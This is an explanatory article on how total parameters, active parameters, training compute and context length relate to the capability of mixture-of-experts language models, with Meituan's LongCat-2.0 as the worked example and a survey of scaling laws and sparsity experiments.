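# Total parameters, active parameters and context length as indicators of AI capability

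## What parameter counts and context windows measure

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it, one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers commonly describe a model by the number of parameters it has in total, the number it uses for each token, and its context window, which is the length of text it accepts at once. News reports often lead with these numbers. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reported that LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and a context window of 1 million tokens. It described the model as equal in scale to V4-Pro, the flagship of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

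Total parameters, active parameters and context length describe how a model is built, but most readers of such a report want to know how well it works. How much the numbers help them judge that depends on what each one counts.

### Tokens, parameters and dense models

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one splits into several. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. LongCat-2.0's vocabulary has 163,840 entries, according to ApX, a website that lists model specifications.

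A parameter is one of the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a vast amount of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in a way that would have improved them. The parameters are fixed when training ends, and the file that a developer releases consists almost entirely of them. If anyone can download that file, the model is an open-weight model, and outsiders can count its parameters. Customers can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs, so they have to rely on the developer's disclosures or on indirect estimates.

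Most of the parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, inside a stack of layers. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token (8,192 numbers in LongCat-2.0). The vector then passes through the layers (38 in LongCat-2.0). A typical layer consists of attention, which brings in information from the other tokens in the input, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the program uses those scores to pick the next token.

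A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so its total and active parameter counts are the same, and giving one number for its size is unlikely to mislead. Most of the largest open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so describing their size requires both counts.

### How a mixture-of-experts model routes a token

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. In LongCat-2.0, ApX lists 768 experts, of which 12 are active at a time. The layer handles a token in four steps:

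1. The router, a small matrix with learned parameters of its own, multiplies the token's vector and produces one score for each expert.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring few and drops the rest.
3. Each chosen expert processes the vector.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

The layer computes the sum of g<sub>i</sub> × E<sub>i</sub>(x) over the chosen experts, where x is the token's vector, E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i and g<sub>i</sub> is that expert's weight. It does not run the other experts on that token.

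Developers generally don't assign experts to subjects such as law or chemistry. They train the router and the experts together, and the router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so two neighbouring words may go through quite different parts of the model. The operator can't know in advance which experts the next token will need, and so has to keep all of them available, even though each token uses only a small fraction of them.

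There are therefore two counts. Total parameters are all those the model stores, and active parameters are those it uses to process one token. Some developers put both counts in the model's name. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, "2.4T" is the total of 2.4 trillion (LMSYS, 2026) and "A95B" stands for 95 billion active. Sparsity is the share of parameters that a model leaves unused for a given token. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or 3%, so its sparsity is 97%.

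Researchers sometimes compute sparsity from the number of experts instead of the number of parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2025 Apple study by Abnar, Shah and colleagues, defines it as (E − K) / E, where E is the number of experts and K is the number the router selects. If the router selects 12 of 768 experts, sparsity is 98.4%. This is higher than the figure computed from parameters because the formula ignores attention and the other parts that run for every token.

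### Memory and computation

The memory needed to store a model is its total number of parameters times the number of bytes each one takes up. Many developers release parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. At that precision, 1.6 trillion parameters need 3.2 terabytes (TB). In an 8-bit format, they need one byte each, or 1.6 TB.

The actual files are somewhat larger. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, a review on the blog of the software vendor eesel, puts the 16-bit release at 3.55 TB and the 8-bit release at 2.05 TB. The difference could arise because developers often keep sensitive parts of an 8-bit model at higher precision, or because the release contains auxiliary layers that the headline count omits, such as those for predicting several tokens ahead. Even the 8-bit version is far too big for one chip. SGLang's *LongCat 2.0*, the documentation of a program for running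 models, specifies eight Nvidia B300 chips for it, or sixteen chips of any of several types with less memory.

Users can shrink the file further by rounding the parameters more coarsely, which is called quantization. *LongCat 2.0 3bit UVMAX*, by the independent developer kernelpool, stores the experts at 3 bits per parameter and attention at 6, and takes up about 730 gigabytes (GB). pipenetwork's *LongCat 2.0 2bit* averages 2.5 bits and takes up roughly 500 GB, a seventh of the original release's size, with almost the same parameter count.

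A model's file size alone doesn't reliably indicate its parameter count. The *SGLang AMD Cookbook* (2026) lists 752 GB for Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, and 555 GB for Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion. Kimi-K2.5 takes less space because its developer, Moonshot AI, released it at lower precision.

The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications. When a vector passes through a matrix, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. LongCat-2.0 needs about 96 billion FLOP per token, compared with 3.2 trillion for a dense model with the same total parameter count. This estimate leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one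 another in attention, which grows with the length of the input and which no parameter count reflects.

An MoE model with 1.6 trillion total parameters and 48 billion active parameters therefore needs as much memory as a dense 1.6-trillion-parameter model but does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense 48-billion-parameter one. Developers choose this design because it lets them add parameters without a proportional increase in computation. Whether the added parameters improve the model as much as they would in a dense one has to be tested empirically, because it cannot be determined from the memory and compute formulas.

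### Training compute, with LongCat-2.0 as the example

Training compute is the number of operations that a developer spends on training a model. For each token of training text it costs three times as much as running the model does. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online guide to the arithmetic of these models, derives the factor from a single matrix. Take a matrix with p parameters and a batch of T tokens:

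- In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. This costs 2pT operations, as in ordinary use.
- In the backward pass, the training program works out how the error depends on each parameter. This is another matrix product of the same size, for a further 2pT.
- The program also has to work out how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, because the layer below needs that result for its own corrections. This adds 2pT more.

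The sum is 6pT. Over a whole training run the formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Total and active parameters are equal in a dense model, so either can be entered in the formula. In an MoE model they can differ greatly, and the active count is the right one, because an expert that the router skips performs no operations on that token. Abnar and colleagues use the formula this way in their MoE experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, also counts only the connections in the active experts in its guide to estimating compute.

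LongCat-2.0 shows how much is at stake. The developer's model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active per token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Someone who entered the total by mistake would get

6 × (1.6 × 10¹²) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

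which is 33 times too much.

Epoch AI's guide also describes how to estimate compute from the number of chips, the time they ran and the speed they sustained. Running this method backwards gives the speed each chip would have needed, which is a rough check on the parameter count used in the formula. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a cluster of 50,000 chips with a steady throughput of over 1 trillion tokens a day. With 48 billion active parameters, each chip would have to sustain about 67 trillion operations per second. This is believable, since the Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, already had a peak of 125 trillion. Mistakenly using the total of 1.6 trillion parameters would require about 2,200 trillion operations per second from each chip, which is implausible because it is more than twice the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's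 much later H100.

Even with the right formula, the estimate is only as certain as its inputs. 杨 puts the training data at more than 30 trillion tokens, while the figure in the model card is more than 35 trillion. Both can be true, but using 30 trillion instead of 35 trillion lowers the estimate by 14%, to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference matters here because it moves the estimate from above to below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which European Union law imposes extra duties. The formula also counts only the tokens entered into it, so any later training not included in the 35 trillion would add to the total.

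### Context windows

The context window is the developer's stated limit on how many tokens a model accepts at once. Instructions, documents and the earlier turns of a conversation must all fit inside it, and usually the model's answer must too. Nugraha notes that in Meituan's own service, the tokens a user reserves for the answer count against the window.

A context window is the limit on a model's input, and the parameter count does not determine it. The window depends on the design of the attention mechanism, the lengths of text used in training, the settings in the released files and the memory the operator has available for long inputs. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on hundreds of billions of tokens at a context length of 1 million tokens, and advertises a window of that length. But according to Nugraha, the released configuration file caps the input at 262,144 tokens, with an option to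 extend it to 983,040. Someone who runs the released model with the default settings therefore gets about a quarter of the advertised window.

Neither figure measures what the model can do with a long text. Researchers measure that by usable context length, the input length up to which a model still meets a set accuracy on a given test. This length depends on the test, and a model may have a long usable length for finding one sentence in a document and a much shorter one for reasoning over the whole document.

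### Why the counts depend on convention

Even with the model file, a parameter count depends on what the person counting decides to include. LongCat-2.0 is a good example because kernelpool's breakdown shows where its parameters are. The right-hand column below follows from how each part works.

| Part of LongCat-2.0 | Parameters stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.47 trillion | 0 to about 23 billion |
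| N-gram embedding tables | 135 billion | a handful of rows |
| Attention and dense feed-forward parts | 31.4 billion | all |
| Token embeddings and output head | 2.8 billion | one row of the embeddings, all of the output head |
| Routers and the attention indexer | 0.6 billion | all |

The N-gram embedding tables hold vectors for short sequences of tokens, whereas an ordinary embedding table holds one vector for each token, so a familiar phrase can have its own entry. The model looks up only the few rows it needs, so the tables' 135 billion parameters take up memory and store learned information but add almost no computation. Meituan includes them in the 1.6 trillion total, which would be about 1.5 trillion without them. Counting them as active because the model uses the tables for every token would raise the active figure from 48 billion to 183 billion and make the compute estimate almost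 four times too high.

N-gram embedding tables make up only 8% of LongCat-2.0's total parameters. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models (2026)* describes a smaller related model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, with 68.5 billion parameters, of which 31.4 billion, or 46%, are N-gram embeddings. For comparison, its developers also trained a version with the same total in which all of the embedding parameters go to additional experts instead.

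In Meituan's models, the active parameter count varies from token to token because the router can select zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged, as well as ordinary experts. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report (2025)*, which describes an earlier model with 560 billion parameters, says this design is meant to spend more computation on the tokens that need it. That model activates between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, and a control mechanism adjusts the routing to keep the average near 27 billion.

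LongCat-2.0 works in the same way, with a range of 33 to 56 billion active parameters according to 杨, which can be derived from the table. About 33 billion parameters run for every token: 31.4 billion in attention and the dense parts, 0.6 billion in the routers and indexer, and roughly 1.4 billion in the output head. A token uses only these if all 12 selections go to zero-computation experts. Each real expert has about 1.9 billion parameters summed over the layers (1.47 trillion divided by 768), so 12 real experts add 23 billion, for a total of 56 billion. An average of 48 billion means that about eight of the 12 selections typically go to real experts. Training compute is calculated from the average because the formula adds up the work over all tokens.

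This reconstruction fits the published range only if it includes the output head and excludes both kinds of embedding table. Other developers count differently. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts (2026)* compares three designs with about 69 billion total parameters each, and its active counts of 3.6 to 3.8 billion exclude both the output head and the embeddings. Excluding the head would lower LongCat-2.0's active count by only about 3%. The effect can be larger in a model with under 4 billion active parameters, because vocabulary size does not shrink in proportion to the rest of the model.

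In addition to these differences in method, secondary sources contain errors. ApX's specification sheet lists "total expert parameters" as 48 billion, which is the active count of the whole model. The experts contain 1.47 trillion parameters, about thirty times as many. A difference of a few per cent between two published counts usually reflects convention and matters little, but a factor of ten or more is a sign that somebody has confused total parameters with active ones.

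### Capability

Capability here means how often a model succeeds at tasks such as fixing a software fault, answering a science question or finding the information it needs in a long document. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. Some combine results from many benchmarks into a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Even on this definition, which model is more capable depends on the task. In the results that Nugraha reproduces from Meituan, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, LongCat-2.0 scored 88.9 and Gemini scored 94.3. The ranking can also depend on who ran the test. Meituan measured most of its own scores in-house but took most of its competitors' scores from the competitors'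 own reports.

Parameters, training compute and context windows are inputs, things that a developer puts into a model. An untrained copy of LongCat-2.0, with its parameters still set at random, would have the same 1.6 trillion total parameters and 48 billion active parameters, but it would produce gibberish. Training compute does reflect that training took place, but the formula doesn't account for the quality of the text or the skill of the developer. Processing 35 trillion tokens of junk would take exactly as much compute as processing 35 trillion tokens of good prose. Inputs can still be useful predictors. Larger models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, so someone who knows nothing else about two models may reasonably bet on the bigger one. But this relationship is statistical, so it needs evidence and can weaken or break.

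Meituan released LongCat-2.5 on 2 November 2026, with stronger visual understanding and coding than LongCat-2.0, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). It has the same parameter counts as LongCat-2.0, 1.6 trillion total and about 48 billion active, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). Meituan changed the training by adding more records of long, many-step tasks and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how well its attempts turn out. It also converted images into tokens that the same network processes together with text. The published scores can't be used to measure how much better the newer model is at coding, because Meituan reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for LongCat-2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for LongCat-2.5.

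## What theory predicts about total and active parameters

Researchers first studied how size affects performance in dense models, where total and active parameters are equal. They trained many models of different sizes and fitted equations, called scaling laws, to the results. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token in text it was not trained on. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. At a loss of 2.58, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%.

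### Dense models need only one size

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues argued that, given enough training text, a dense model's loss depends on its parameter count N through a simple power law. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, restate it as

L = (N<sub>c</sub> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>, with N<sub>c</sub> = 8.8 × 10¹³.

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Clark and colleagues fitted the same law to their own dense models and got almost the same exponent, 0.078.

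Hoffmann and colleagues added the amount of training text in 2022. Their equation, usually called the Chinchilla formula after a model they trained, is

L = L<sub>0</sub> + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>.

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- L<sub>0</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. Many papers write it as E, which MoE papers also use for the number of experts.
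- A / N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B / D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to small models trained on filtered web text. With the fitted values, a dense model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of 1.36 + 0.70 + 0.51, or about 2.58. Ten times as many parameters would lower the loss to 2.34, and ten times as much text would lower it to 2.39. Without more text, adding parameters could not lower it below 1.87. So even for dense models, a parameter count is little use for predicting loss unless the amount of training text is also known.

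A dense model's capacity to store what it learns and its computation per token both grow in proportion to the parameter count, N, so the formula works regardless of which one lowers the loss.

In an MoE model, the total and active parameter counts differ, so it is unclear which to use as N in the formula for dense models. For LongCat-2.0, the size term is 0.35 with the 48 billion active parameters and 0.18 with the total of 1.6 trillion. The difference is larger than the whole data term for 35 trillion tokens, which is 0.12. These values lie far outside the range of the experiments, so they don't forecast LongCat-2.0's loss, but they show how much the formula's result depends on which count is used.

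### Scaling laws for models with experts

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models in six sizes, some dense and others with between 2 and 512 experts. They tried three quite different ways of assigning tokens to experts, and the same form of equation fitted all three:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c (log N × log Ê) + d.

Here N is the number of active parameters, and the term a log N is Kaplan's power law again. The term b log Ê is a similar power law for the number of experts. Total parameters enter the equation through this term, since adding experts at a fixed active count raises only the total. Ê is an adjusted number of experts that levels off as experts are added, so the five-hundredth expert helps far less than the fifth. The constant d sets the overall level.

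Without the product term, whose coefficient is c, the equation's predictions of loss were sometimes off by more than 0.2, mainly because it underestimated the loss of large models with many experts. In the data, adding experts reduced loss less in models with more active parameters.

Taken at face value, this would make total parameters a poor guide to the largest models. But Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. According to Abnar and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ludziejewski's group attributed the shrinking benefit partly to that choice. The group's 2025 law therefore lets the amount of text vary too:

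L = L<sub>0</sub> + a Ê<sup>δ</sup> N<sup>α + γ ln Ê</sup> + b Ê<sup>ω</sup> D<sup>β + ζ ln Ê</sup>.

For any fixed number of experts, this is the Chinchilla formula with constants specific to that number, so it is easier to read as a table. The floor L<sub>0</sub> is 1.36 for every number of experts.

| Experts | A (size) | α (size) | B (data) | β (data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4 | 0.182 | 54.0 | 0.197 |
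| 8 | 21.8 | 0.168 | 119.9 | 0.234 |
| 32 | 16.5 | 0.156 | 234.7 | 0.265 |

Adding experts lowers A, which helps small models, but it also lowers α, so the advantage fades as the active parameter count grows. In the data term, adding experts raises both B and β. The higher B is a handicap when there is little training text, but the higher β makes the loss fall faster as text is added. Beyond roughly 2 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards, the net effect on the data term is an advantage.

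The constants also imply that adding experts stops improving the size term at about 13 billion active parameters. Beyond that, extra experts would help only through the data term. The largest model in the experiments had 2.7 billion active parameters, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, the predicted limit explains how Clark and colleagues could see the benefit fade when they held the text fixed, and it suggests that a large total helps much less in a model trained on too little text.

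Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted the law to more than 280 models, none with more than 5 billion total parameters. The law's largest error on held-out runs was 0.018. In these models, each token used one expert, and each expert was as big as the feed-forward network of the matching dense model. The law doesn't cover current designs, which use several experts per token, chosen from hundreds of smaller ones.

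Abnar and colleagues put total parameters into the equation directly. In their version N is the total and S is sparsity:

L = L<sub>0</sub> + a / N<sup>α</sup> + b / D<sup>β</sup> + c / (1 − S)<sup>λ</sup> + d / ((1 − S)<sup>δ</sup> N<sup>γ</sup>).

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula. 1 − S is roughly the share of parameters that are active, so (1 − S) × N is roughly the active count. When δ and γ are similar, the last term therefore acts as a penalty for having few active parameters. The fitted λ is negative, so the term with c shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The equation can therefore represent a trade-off in which sparsity helps up to a point, then hurts because too little computation is left for each token.

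Later laws add more variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five: training tokens, total parameters, active parameters, the number of active experts, and the proportion of those experts that are shared, meaning every token uses them. Researchers have not agreed on a final form. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) loosely summarizes the field as reaching different conclusions but agreeing that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most.

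### How much a parameter can store

All these laws predict loss averaged over every kind of text, so they don't show whether a model with many total parameters but few active ones is good at the same things as a dense model with equal loss. The two might differ in how much they can store, since storage is the obvious use for idle parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises two measurements of how much a parameter can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues (2025) found about 3.6 bits. At those rates, a trillion parameters could store 250 to 450 gigabytes, which is between an eighth and a quarter of the 2,000 gigabytes the model's file would take up at 16 bits per parameter.

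The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li used artificial facts, each with a name, an attribute and a value, and their figure assumes ideal training, whereas real text mentions many facts only once or twice. Repetition matters a great deal for memorisation. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Morris and colleagues measured how much GPT-style models memorise about their particular training data, excluding general patterns that also help with new text. Their figure assumes that the model has seen enough data to fill its capacity.

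Both figures are better read as upper limits than as estimates of how much factual knowledge a given model holds, because only some of its parameters are available for facts. Li divides parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Li argues that better training methods can fit the same procedures into fewer parameters, but can't shrink arbitrary facts in this way. For example, the year a museum opened takes about 9 bits to store, even if it is already known to fall within the last 500 years, and it can't be worked out by reasoning. Outsiders can therefore put a lower bound on the size of a closed model by testing how many such facts it can reproduce.

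An expert retains its stored knowledge while it is idle, so total parameters should be the relevant count for how much a model knows. This holds only if the router sends a question to the expert that stores the answer.

### What extra experts can and cannot do

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, proved that routing can work well enough for this, at least in a simple model. They studied a network with one attention layer, followed by either a dense feed-forward network or K experts, of which the router picks one per input. The task is to memorise an arbitrary label, +1 or −1, for each of n random inputs. There is no pattern to learn, so the network has to store every label.

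To fit any binary labelling of n inputs, a dense network needs a number of parameters that grows roughly in proportion to n. This is because there are 2<sup>n</sup> such labellings, but a network with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2<sup>cW</sup> possible settings. If cW is less than n, the network cannot produce some of the labellings.

An MoE network needs about as many parameters in total, but far fewer active ones. The router in the proof looks at the signs of a few numbers in the input, which splits the inputs almost evenly among the experts, and each expert then memorises only its own share of about n/K. The active count is about n/K + Km, where m is the width of the network, meaning the length of the vector that represents a token, and Km is the size of the router. With a billion inputs, a width of 1,000 and 1,000 experts, that comes to around 2 million active parameters,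 compared with a billion for the dense network. (The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the rough proportion means anything.)

For some reasoning problems, extra experts don't help at all. Jelassi and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them, contains a point linked to both the start and the destination.

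1. One part of the input lists the points linked to the start, and another part lists those linked to the destination. The network has to find out whether the lists overlap.
2. A classic result in communication theory says that two people who each hold one list can't settle this, in the worst case, without exchanging an amount of information proportional to the number of points.
3. In the network, this information has to pass through attention, whose output is a limited set of numbers. Its capacity depends on the width m times the number of attention heads H, which are separate copies of the attention step that run side by side.
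4. So m × H has to be at least on the order of V / log T, where V is the number of points and T is the length of the input.
5. The experts come after attention. If attention has already lost the information, no expert can restore it, however many there are.

A dense network of width V can solve the problem with one attention head. Attention averages the input so that each point has its own entry in the result, and the entry is twice as large if the point appears in both lists. The feed-forward network then only has to check whether any entry is above a threshold.

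The comparison with dense networks gets worse for MoE networks when both have the same total parameters. Parameters grow with the square of width, so a network that divides the same total among K experts has to be narrower by a factor of √K, which makes it an eighth as wide with 64 experts. Once K exceeds roughly (log T)², the MoE network is too narrow to solve a problem that the dense network can solve.

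The theorem's limit is on width and attention heads, so the result is not quite that "reasoning depends on active parameters", as people often summarize it. Routing each token to eight experts instead of two raises the active count without relaxing the limit. Jelassi and colleagues can treat width and active parameters as equivalent in their experiments because they keep the depth fixed and always use two experts per token. In released models, the active count is only a rough proxy for width.

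The theorem also covers only one layer and one pass through the network. Real models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps, which would let a narrow model check the points one at a time. The proof does show that a large total parameter count is useless by itself for some problems.

### The square-root rule

A popular shortcut combines the two counts into one. It treats an MoE model as equal to a dense model whose size is their geometric mean:

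dense equivalent ≈ √(total × active).

It is unclear who first proposed using the geometric mean of total and active parameters. An early trace is a Stanford lecture by Albert Jiang of the French developer Mistral AI. Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), an automatic summary of the lecture, lists the geometric mean as a good rule of thumb for capability, but adds that it depends on the quality of training and on how efficiently the model learns from its tokens. The summary gives no derivation.

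DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. The geometric-mean rule treats it as equivalent to a dense model with √(671 × 37) ≈ 158 billion parameters. The same rule gives 277 billion for LongCat-2.0. Epoch AI also places MoE models between dense models of their active and total sizes, but in terms of the cost of running them, not their capability.

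The rule would be exact only if loss depended on total × active, so that a 10% increase in either count helped equally. In the equation of Clark and colleagues, this would require b to be exactly half of a, the product term to be zero, and the benefit of adding experts never to level off. They found that the product term matters and that the benefit does level off. There is also no theoretical reason for the exponent to be one half. Any weighted average of the two counts would be correct for a dense model, where they are equal.

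As a check, the table below applies the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues to three MoE models from their experiments. The last column gives the size of a dense model with the same predicted loss after training on the same 16 billion tokens.

| MoE model | Square-root rule | Dense model with equal predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 billion total, 1.1 billion active, 4 experts | 1.8 billion | 1.5 billion |
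| 3.3 billion total, 0.68 billion active, 8 experts | 1.5 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 5.0 billion total, 0.32 billion active, 32 experts | 1.3 billion | 0.9 billion |

The rule is roughly right, but its estimates are 19% to 36% too high, and the error grows with the number of experts. The law's typical error would change the last column by only about 5%. More training narrows the gap somewhat. After 80 billion tokens, the first model's equivalent rises to 1.6 billion parameters.

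These results fit better if total parameters have an exponent of about one third and active parameters about two thirds. With those weights, DeepSeek-V3 would be equivalent to 97 billion dense parameters instead of 158 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has derived. The lower figure isn't a better estimate, because DeepSeek-V3 is more than a hundred times larger than any model in the experiments, and especially because Ludziejewski and colleagues expect smaller, more numerous experts to increase the benefit.

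Informal comparisons of released models disagree on whether the rule rates MoE models too low or too high. Kellogg (2025) observed in *Bluesky Thread* that the dense Qwen3-32B is only slightly better than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the rule equates to a dense model of just 9.5 billion parameters. Hacker News commenter suprjami described a Qwen 3.5 model with 122 billion total and 10 billion active parameters as level with a dense 27-billion-parameter model, below the rule's estimate of 35 billion. Another commenter replied that the rule was years old and no longer relevant. These comparisons rest on a handful of benchmarks and can't separate the effects of size from those of training. If recall and reasoning depend on different parameter counts, an MoE model's dense equivalent also varies with the test.

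### Predictions that experiments can check

Together, the scaling laws, the storage argument and the theorems make fairly specific predictions.

| What a test measures | Count it should follow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of rare facts without looking them up | Total | Idle experts still store facts |
| Problems that require combining many parts of the input in one pass | Active, as a stand-in for width | Experts can't restore what attention has lost |
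| Questions about a text supplied in the input | Mostly active | The answer is in the input, so little storage is needed |
| Average loss on ordinary text | Both | Ordinary text calls for both facts and reasoning |

The prediction about recall would be the easiest to disprove. Two models with the same number of total parameters and similar training text should recall roughly the same number of rare facts, even if one activates ten times as many parameters as the other. Li also predicts that each tenfold increase in total parameters should add roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's recall score, because some facts appear all over the web and most appear hardly anywhere.

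The theory predicts that if the width stays fixed and only the number of experts grows, reasoning scores should plateau while recall continues to rise. The plateau should be clearest when the model has to answer immediately, because writing intermediate steps adds computation that the active parameter count doesn't reflect.

A fair test has to vary either total or active parameters while holding the other fixed, and control for the amount of training text. Under a fixed compute budget, a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens, so its scores may rise because of the extra text rather than the difference in parameters.

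## Training experiments that vary total and active parameters separately

Researchers vary the two counts separately by changing either the number of experts, which mainly changes the total, or the number that the router picks, which changes the active count. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure experts, the router has to pick four experts to match a dense model's computation if each expert is a quarter of the size of the dense feed-forward network.

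Deciding what else to hold constant is harder. Suppose two models each have 10 billion total parameters, but one uses 1 billion per token and the other uses 2 billion. If both train on 100 billion tokens, the second uses twice as much compute. If both get the same compute, the second trains on half as much text. Researchers have to accept one of these differences, and much of the apparent disagreement between their studies comes from this choice.

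### Equal training compute

Abnar and colleagues trained models with fixed compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, at seven levels of sparsity from 0 (dense) to 98%. The training data was an open collection of web text, code and encyclopedia articles. For each budget, they looked for the combination of total and active parameters with the lowest loss.

Sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget. As sparsity rose, the best total size increased and the best active size decreased. The extra inactive parameters gave the model more capacity, and the smaller active part let it train on more text with the same compute. For example, with 10²⁰ FLOP, a model with 1 billion active parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and one with 500 million can train on about 33 billion. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same three trends from separate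 training runs at five budgets, though it defines sparsity differently.

Active parameters still matter, since at any given sparsity a larger compute budget called for more of them as well as more total parameters. The best active count falls as sparsity rises because, within a fixed budget, each added active parameter leaves less compute for training text, and a sparser model can add capacity with less compute.

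The advantage of sparsity also depends on having enough memory for more total parameters. When Abnar and colleagues fixed both total parameters and compute, increasing sparsity beyond an optimal level raised the loss. For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, dense models were best at most compute budgets. For much larger totals, the optimal sparsity approached 100%. Raising the compute budget while keeping the total fixed generally favoured denser models, presumably because a small model trained on plenty of text gains more from extra computation per token.

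These models trained for about as long as was optimal for their compute budgets. Commercial developers usually train smaller models for much longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. Abnar and colleagues also counted only arithmetic operations, leaving out memory use and communication between chips, which can increase with sparsity.

### Efficiency leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, asked how much compute a mixture-of-experts design saves. The researchers, from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, defined efficiency leverage as

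efficiency leverage = compute a dense model needs / compute an MoE model needs,

where both models reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the MoE model gets there with half the compute.

The researchers trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main series, they held the computation per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, so the share of experts used for each token ranged from 100% to 0.8%. They first searched for good learning rates and batch sizes at different compute budgets. They then trained each model on more than three times its compute-optimal amount of text, which is closer to commercial practice.

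Loss fell with every cut in the active share, and the lowest share tested, 0.8%, gave the best result at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Leverage also grew with the budget. But the benefit shrinks at the lowest shares. In the fitted law, a nearly fourfold cut in the active share, from 3.1% to 0.8%, has the effect of only a twofold cut.

The law predicted a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active. To check this, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used 7.2 times as much compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the benchmark scores were close:

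| Benchmark group (average score) | Ling-mini-beta | Dense, 6.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 56.2 | 55.8 |
| Professional knowledge | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 71.6 | 69.2 |
| Code | 39.8 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| All benchmarks | 45.5 | 44.0 |

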